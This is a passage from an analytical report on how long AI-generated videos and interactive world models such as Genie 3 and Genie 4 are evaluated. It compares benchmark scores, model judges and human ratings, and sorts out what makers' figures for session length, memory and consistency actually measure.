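Other benchmarks suggest a closer link. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports "non-negligible" correlations between automatic scores for videos from 17 methods. Videos with better pictures also tended to score higher for consistency over time, motion and meeting viewers' expectations. *LongAV-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for videos of one to two minutes, publishes average scores for 11 systems. In its test with written prompts, the averages for visual quality and long-range continuity have a correlation of 0.94. A model judge gave both scores, so some of this correlation may come from the judge's general preference for certain videos. Smoothness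 at the boundaries between events has a correlation of only 0.46 with continuity. HunyuanVideo 1.5 has the best boundary score, 4.16 out of 5, but a continuity score of 1.92.

Better models tend to have both better picture quality and more consistent stories and faces, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for the relationship between the two. Among videos from the same model, the link seems to weaken or disappear. A picture-quality score can therefore help a developer choose between models, but it barely helps a reviewer find which of one model's videos has a broken story or a changed face.

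Long-CODE's own score agrees with the human raters far better than the other scores do, mostly because of its model judge. The judge alone had correlations of about 0.6 with each of the three ratings. The other half of the score, which checks whether the video gives each shot the emphasis its prompt suggests, had correlations of 0.21 to 0.26. For each evaluation, the judge was also given three example videos with human scores, so it may have learned how these raters use the scale.

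### Agreement with people on longer videos

Zheng and colleagues asked three experienced annotators to rate 5% of their generated videos, or about 200. The table gives the rank correlations of the annotators' ratings with Zheng and colleagues' own scores and with those of VBench-Long.

| Quality | LoCoT2V-Bench | VBench-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.67 | 0.18 |
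| Consistency of characters | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Consistency of background | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The new scores agree least with people on consistency, the quality closest to drift. To score characters, a tracking program finds each person, a model judge confirms the match, and the score compares every appearance with the clearest one. The background score compares neighbouring frames, so it should hardly register slow change. It may agree with people partly because flickering, unstable videos also look bad in other ways. When Zheng and colleagues masked the characters so that only the background counted, the score's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

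*LongAV-Compass* reports much higher correlations from a pilot study of 40 cases: 0.917 for content, 0.935 for visual quality and 0.867 for stability over the whole video. The study calculates how often each model beats the others according to people and according to the benchmark, then correlates the two sets of win rates, so the figures measure agreement about models rather than individual videos.

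Averaging in this way can make an unreliable score look excellent. Suppose that differences between models account for only a tenth of the variation in both the score and the human ratings, and the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation between the score and the ratings is then 0.1 for single videos, but 0.82 for averages over 40 videos per model. A benchmark can therefore rank models well even if its score for any one video is nearly useless.

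Inbasekar and colleagues collected 2,696 human comparisons from seven people, using clips of five to eight seconds. Two raters judging the same pair agreed on the better clip only 66.9% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.273. The combined votes still divided six models into three clear groups. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement between raters probably reflects different tastes rather than carelessness.

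Inbasekar and colleagues' model judge ranked the six models in the same order as people did. They treat this as agreement about the three groups only, because neither people nor the judge could reliably separate models within a group.

### What a model judge gets to see

A model judge rarely receives the whole video. VideoScore accepts at most 48 frames. For their short clips, Inbasekar and colleagues used 32 frames for questions about the overall picture and 16 for the consistency of people and places. For flicker, motion and physics, they used about 12 frames from the first two seconds because they expected such faults to be clearest when an action begins.

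These settings would work badly for a one-minute video. With 32 evenly spaced frames, samples are almost two seconds apart, so a half-second fault has a 27% chance of appearing in any of them. With 16 frames, the chance is 13%. Even if a frame catches the fault, the judge gets only a still image of, for example, a bent leg, and can't see how the leg moved. Sampling only the first two seconds would miss everything that builds up later.

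A judge needs to see early and late frames together to detect slow change, as in WorldRoamBench's test of whether a character has changed. *LongAV-Compass* gives the judge a low-frame-rate preview of the complete video when scoring continuity. For visual quality, it shows the judge one event at a time, so the judge might miss colours that shift over a minute but look acceptable in every event. Neither SLVMEval nor Long-CODE tests whether judges notice gradual change. Such a test would be easy to build, for example by raising the saturation of a real video very slightly from each frame to the next.

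Results depend heavily on which model is the judge and on whether it works from frames or captions. Given the same kind of frame sample, GPT-5 detected lower resolution in 86% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 48%. When Matsuda and colleagues had each judge work from written captions of the two videos, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on replaced backgrounds rose from 50% to 73%, but GPT-5's accuracy on resolution fell from 86% to 46%, presumably because captions seldom mention slight blur.

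The wording of a question can also bias the answer. Inbasekar and colleagues warn that a judge asked whether the physics is correct tends to answer yes unless the failure is catastrophic, so they use detailed questions with a scale from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues had one model describe the video without telling it what the video was supposed to show, then had a second model score the video from the description and the video itself. For nearly every quality they tested, these scores agreed better with people's judgments than scores from a single model asked directly.

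Changing the judge makes scores from different papers hard to compare. HeliosBench originally used a single GPT-5.2 call to rate how natural a video looks, while Ge and colleagues used three Gemini-2.5-Pro calls for their MovieRoll tests. If the new judge's ratings were two points higher, a model's total would rise by about 0.5, more than the 0.3-point gap between Helios-Base and LongLive in the 60-second results. The ranking within the MovieRoll tests is more reliable, because every model had the same judge. Ge and colleagues also ran a user study in which a majority preferred MovieRoll-Distilled to each of the other models.

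A model judge can score the same video differently the second time. Inbasekar and colleagues left their judge's random variation at the default setting, while Tang and colleagues average the scores from three rounds. *LongAV-Compass* records the exact version and date of its judge, since a company may change a model but keep the same model name.

A judge may do better when asked about one short segment instead of the whole video, but the evidence is only indirect. In *SLVMEval*, accuracy tended to fall with length, and the five damaged clips make up a smaller share of a longer video, which suggests that cutting out the right segment would help. *LoCoT2V-Bench* instead kept the whole video and asked narrower questions, which didn't help. A long series of questions about individual scenes had a correlation of 0.53 with the annotators, against 0.67 for one overall score. A direct test would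 give the same judge the same fault twice, once in a short segment and once in the full video.

### Saving a reviewer's time

A rater needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to watch 200 one-minute videos, but only 10 minutes to watch the worst-scoring three seconds of each. The shorter viewing should catch most collapses into blur or blocks of colour, but it usually misses faults that don't affect the score. If a runner's legs bend the wrong way for half a second and the score doesn't change, the three seconds shown are effectively arbitrary, with about a 4% chance of containing the whole fault. The rater is also likely to miss a changed face or a rearranged room, because either can look normal for three seconds.

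People can spot some faults in long videos by skimming. The average pair of videos in *SLVMEval* takes 38 minutes to watch in full, but the workers earned about 108 yen per task, which is roughly six minutes' pay at Japan's minimum wage. Most of them must have skipped through the videos with the seek bar, yet they usually chose correctly. However, the faults were large, and the workers knew what kind to look for.

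Several aids could recover some of what the three-second check misses:

- **A curve of quality over time** shows whether a drop is brief or lasting and lets the reviewer jump to it. Researchers publish such curves as averages over many videos, but the studies described here didn't test them with reviewers.
- **Side-by-side views** of a place before and after the camera leaves, or of a face early and late in the video, expose changes that no single segment can show. At five seconds per pair, 200 pairs take about 17 minutes. Crowd workers and annotators have used side-by-side players in *SLVMEval* and in the study by Inbasekar and colleagues, but to compare two different videos, not two moments of one.
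- **A link to the suspicious stretch** comes closest to a feature that people have used on long videos, since *SLVMEval* required its workers to visit the damage. The results for lower resolution show that someone can look at the right seconds and still see nothing wrong.
- **A minimum viewing time** discourages careless answers. Inbasekar and colleagues locked the vote buttons for 10 seconds, long enough to play their clips in full. For a one-minute video, the same lock would guarantee only a sixth of the running time.

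None of these studies compared reviewers with and without an aid, so how much time an aid saves and how many faults reviewers miss when using one are both unknown. A team can estimate how often faults are missed in its own videos by also watching a random sample in full. Watching 20 one-minute videos takes 20 minutes. If none of them contains a fault that the quick check missed, the team can be 95% confident that such faults affect fewer than about 14% of its videos. Getting that limit below 5% would take about 60 videos with no missed faults.

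## What released systems show, and what their makers report

The public evidence for most commercial world models consists of recordings chosen by the maker, a list of known limitations, and a figure in seconds or minutes. That figure can refer to any of three durations, which news reports often confuse.

### Session length, memory and consistency

Session length is how long a user can explore before the system stops. Memory reach is how far back the model can use an earlier view to redraw the same place. Consistency time is how long a scene lasts before its objects, layout or picture quality visibly change.

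Each duration is a poor guide to the others. A model with a five-second rolling window can run all day, but it keeps no frames of a room the user left more than five seconds ago. A model that archives every frame has unlimited memory reach, but its scenes may decay because the archived frames contain errors. Session length also limits how far the other two can be tested. If a player looks at a statue for the first and last five seconds of a 60-second session, the statue is out of view for at most 50 seconds, so the session can't test memory over a longer gap.

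Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe the world model that Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. They report that users can interact with it for a few minutes, that its environments stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that its visual memory goes back as far as one minute.

A scene can stay consistent for longer than the model's memory lasts if the player never turns back, or turns back often. Suppose the memory covers exactly one minute, and a player glances at a fountain every 50 seconds. At 0:50 the model can still use the original view, but at 1:40 it has only the version it generated at 0:50, and by 5:00 the fountain is a copy six steps removed from the original. The fountain never left the model's memory completely, but each copy could have changed it slightly.

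### From Oasis to Genie 3

Anyone with a Chrome browser could try Oasis, the model from Decart and Etched that loses its surroundings when the camera tilts up to the sky. Willison (2024) noticed that looking straight down at the ground had the same effect, a test any reader could repeat in under a minute. Outsiders could not try Genie 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2024, so they had to rely on the company's account and recordings.

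Reported durations for Genie 2 vary with what is measured. *Game Worlds on Tap* says the model's output stayed consistent for up to a minute. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* calls 60 seconds a theoretical limit and says the model often started to hallucinate much earlier. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) puts its memory of places out of view at only about 10 seconds, so mistaking the one-minute figure for memory would overstate about sixfold how long a player could safely look away.

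Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, so a one-minute memory covers 1,440 frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that the model has to refer back to relevant parts of this history several times a second as new commands arrive, but they don't explain how it finds those parts. They call the model's consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it doesn't depend on a separate 3D model of the scene.

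The main illustration from Genie 3's makers shows a Greek temple at 0:00, 0:20 and 0:40, with trees that stay the same as they go in and out of view. This is good evidence that Genie 3 can restore objects that have left the view. But the example lasts only 40 seconds, which is shorter than the claimed memory and far shorter than several minutes.

In a later talk at the Game Developers Conference, Google said that the current model keeps a world consistent for around a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*. After that, TechSpot reports, the scene quickly turns into chaotic, hallucinated graphics. This contradicts the original announcement, which claimed several minutes. TechSpot also reports that the first release of Genie 3 managed only a few seconds, which doesn't match the announcement either, so the article may have mixed up different models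 or durations.

WorldRoamBench independently tests the memory claim. On long videos, Genie 3 had the best first-person memory score of the 12 models, though its score was clearly lower than on short ones. This supports a memory well beyond Genie 2's 10 seconds, but the benchmark stops at 60 seconds, so it doesn't test the claim of several minutes.

### Why a session cap can hide forgetting

Project Genie, the web application through which Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers in January 2026, limited each generation to 60 seconds. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) lists this among the prototype's limitations. ITdaily's *Google Launches Project Genie* notes that the underlying technology could handle longer interactions. According to Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*, Google explained that every session occupies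 a dedicated chip, so a short limit lets more people try the system.

The one-minute cap on sessions still affected what users could see, because a model with a one-minute memory could use the opening view throughout the session. On 18 November 2026, Google raised the limit for Genie 3 to three minutes, as it announced in *Genie 4 is now available*. A player can now leave the starting square, explore for two minutes and come back. If the model's memory still lasts one minute, users will see more forgetting than before, even though the model is no worse.

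The same update lets users link several worlds into a longer journey. Each world can stay the same length, so the length of a linked journey doesn't show how well the system maintains memory or consistency.

Rivas and colleagues also warn that characters can be hard to control or slow to respond. On this point, Google's warning is consistent with Genie 3's low per-key accuracy in WorldRoamBench. In November, Google still listed camera delay as an unsolved problem for Genie 3 and Genie 4.

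### The two minutes of Genie 4

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced DeepMind's next model on 27 October 2026. Users can change the weather, add a character or move the camera by typing a request during the simulation, and the model generates sound along with the picture.

The figure for Genie 4 that spread fastest was two minutes, but reports differ on what it measures. Infobae's *Google presentó Genie 4, una IA que crea mundos con sonido* (2026), citing TechCrunch and The Verge, reports that a scene stays coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. The Indian Express also presents the figure as how long a scene stays consistent. kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* instead reports the doubling, from one minute to two, as an increase in how long a user can interact with the world.

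Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives a session length of "a few minutes". TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that environments stay coherent for "a few minutes", which may be the session length presented as a coherence time. Three weeks after the announcement, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cited the official page in reporting that sessions currently last about one minute. Google may have shortened the sessions, or changed how it describes them, when it opened the model to subscribers.

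The table sorts the figures by what each source says they measure.

| Release | Session length | Memory reach | Consistency time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2, December 2024 | not given | about 10 seconds | up to 1 minute, often much less |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | a few minutes | up to 1 minute | several minutes |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie, January 2026 | 60 seconds | not given | about 1 minute, according to the later talk |
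| Genie 3 in Project Genie, November 2026 | 3 minutes | not given | not given |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | a few minutes, or 2 minutes | not given | up to 2 minutes |
| Genie 4 in Project Genie, November 2026 | about 1 minute | not given | not given |

The claim "twice as long as Genie 3" is hard to reconcile with Genie 3's announcement. In August 2025, DeepMind reported one minute of memory and "several minutes" of consistency, and two minutes is double only the memory figure. The two-minute figure may describe memory, or the comparison may use the lower consistency figure from the conference talk. Subscribers can't easily check, because their sessions last only one minute.

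DeepMind is more specific, warning on its product page that visual details and object permanence can drift, especially when a simulation runs longer, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Error accumulation and forgetting are familiar problems with long runs and movement, but edits create a different difficulty. If a user asks for snow, the model has to repaint almost every surface while keeping the objects underneath unchanged.

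### The Gemini model that watches the scene

Several of Google's Gemini models work alongside Genie 4. Gemini Omni helps make appearance and behaviour realistic, and others interpret the user's requests and help keep events coherent. In one arrangement, a fast model called Gemini 3.8 Flash acts as a guide. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) and Mynavi News describe roughly the following process:

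1. Gemini receives a goal and divides it into steps.
2. It watches the generated scene as the simulation runs.
3. It checks whether each step has succeeded.
4. If a step fails, the world changes or the user intervenes, it revises the plan.

Suppose a character is supposed to fill a glass and carry it to a table. If the glass is still empty after the pouring, Gemini can prompt for the pouring again before the character walks away. A written plan can also preserve facts that have left the video model's memory, such as that the glass is full.

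This should help most with missing events and least with small visual changes. A description like "a full glass on the table" doesn't specify the exact shape of the glass or the grain of the wood. The guide also examines frames that Genie has already generated, so the user may see a mistake before Gemini can respond to it. Gemini also has to detect the mistake, which model judges often fail to do even when they aren't working in real time.

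DeepMind hasn't published a comparison of the same worlds with and without the guide, so it's unknown how much the guide reduces drift. Google describes a similar observer in Project Genie as an optional addition that suggests where to go next or triggers events, and doesn't mention it repairing damaged scenes.

### Worlds without a time limit

Other companies promise unlimited sessions instead of giving a figure in minutes. Runway's GWM Worlds 2, which came out a couple of months before Genie 4 and also generates sound, has no preset session length. This claim is only about session length, and a model with a short rolling window could meet it.

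*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* claims "infinite" rollout for its model, ABot-World-0. No test can confirm this, so the longest measured run is only a lower bound on how long the model can run. The paper also counts a frozen scene as drift, so a model can keep producing frames and still have drifted.

World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, says that users can interact with its real-time model, RTFM, indefinitely and that the world will never be forgotten. RTFM stores frames with the camera's position and direction, then uses nearby ones to draw a new view. This design can keep the first view of a room available after an hour, but the open models that retrieve earlier frames still had much lower WorldRoamBench memory scores on long videos than on short ones. RTFM may do better, but WorldRoamBench and R2M-Bench don't include it. They also don't include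 GWM Worlds 2 or Genie 4.

### Keeping the world in program code

Code World Model 2.0's makers showed a 30-minute driving demonstration in which ordinary program code holds the state of the world, so the neural network that produces the picture does not have to remember it. In such a design, the program might store the positions of the road, buildings and every car. When the player steers, the program would calculate new positions and pass them to the network, which would draw the next frame.

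A house at a fixed position in the program is still there after half an hour. Errors in the picture can't move it, because the program doesn't read its state from the picture. Chaotic motion, such as two cars colliding, is no longer a prediction problem either, because the program's result is what happened in that world and there is no separate true outcome to drift from.

The network still has to draw the state accurately. It might place a car 15 metres ahead when the program has it at 10, so that the player brakes too late. It might also draw the right house in the right place but with different windows on the second visit, because the program may store the building's size but not its window pattern. Colour errors can still accumulate if the network uses its own recent frames to keep the picture smooth, but surfaces may flicker if it doesn't.

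Drawing errors are easier to measure than forgetting in an ordinary video model, because the program provides the correct answer. A tester can compare a car's position on screen with its stored position in the first minute and again in the thirtieth. But the simulator-guided generator in *MotionCore* made modest gains, which suggests that guidance doesn't ensure a good picture.

With this design, only what the program represents can reliably last. Suppose the player's car breaks the mirror of a parked van. If the program stores the van's position but not its damage, the mirror may be whole again when the player returns. A person or a language model has to write a rule for every kind of lasting change. A model that works only with frames can attempt anything that resembles its training footage. Parker-Holder and Fruchter make this argument for Genie 3, whose worlds they consider richer and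 more dynamic than those built on an explicit 3D representation.

Driving also suits the program-based approach because roads and vehicles follow fairly simple rules, and a short list of positions and speeds covers much of what matters to the driver. A kitchen where a cook chops, spills and mixes things would need a much longer list. The 30-minute demonstration also provides little evidence about whether buildings look the same when the driver returns to them, unless the route passes the same ones more than once.

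Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, predicted more hybrid models in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a live simulation, according to Infobae. In an early experiment, another Gemini model planned a robot's actions and sent the steps to Genie 4 as captions. Captions give looser control than coordinates. For example, "Move the red piece forward" specifies an event but doesn't fix the positions of the other pieces on the board.

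### How much a demonstration proves

A recording can prove that a success or a failure is possible. The temple video shows that Genie 3 restored a group of trees at least once, and a recorded 30-minute drive shows that a system ran for 30 minutes. A company's admission of drift is also strong evidence that drift occurs, since the company has little reason to invent faults in its product.

Selected examples, whether successes or failures, do not show how often a model succeeds or fails. If a model keeps a scene intact for two minutes in 10% of runs, a company that records 30 runs has a 96% chance of getting at least one good one to publish. The phrase "up to two minutes" also does not show how often scenes last that long. If scenes broke at a constant rate and lasted 30 seconds on average, about one run in 55 would still reach two minutes.

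A few successes are weak evidence, even if they weren't cherry-picked. At the 95% confidence level, five clean runs out of five are compatible with a success rate as low as 55%, and a single clean 30-minute run is compatible with an average of one failure every 10 minutes.

The choice of scene also affects how noticeable errors are. DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 includes a meadow of wildflowers and a pond covered in lily pads, where few viewers would notice a missing flower or leaf. It also includes a room packed with thousands of porcelain animals, which would be a demanding test if the camera left and returned. Another prompt asks for exactly two axolotls and forbids extra legs. This wording suggests that its writer wanted to prevent extra animals and limbs, but it doesn't show how often they appeared.

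The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, describes a hypothetical visitor who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. The example raises the question of whether the system maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what the world should look like next. Viewers can't tell from recordings alone, because both kinds of system could produce the same successful video. When a company doesn't disclose its method, outsiders also can't tell whether a good result came from the video model, an archive of earlier frames, a second model watching the scene, or an easy route.

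Public access to Genie 3's three-minute sessions makes a better test possible. A tester could choose 20 starting scenes in advance and return to the opening view of each after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, using a new session for each return. The 80 sessions would take at most four hours. If the tester kept every result, including sessions in which the camera missed its target, the test would show whether failures become more common beyond the claimed one-minute memory. The rates would still be rough. If 10 of the 20 scenes had changed after 90 seconds, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.
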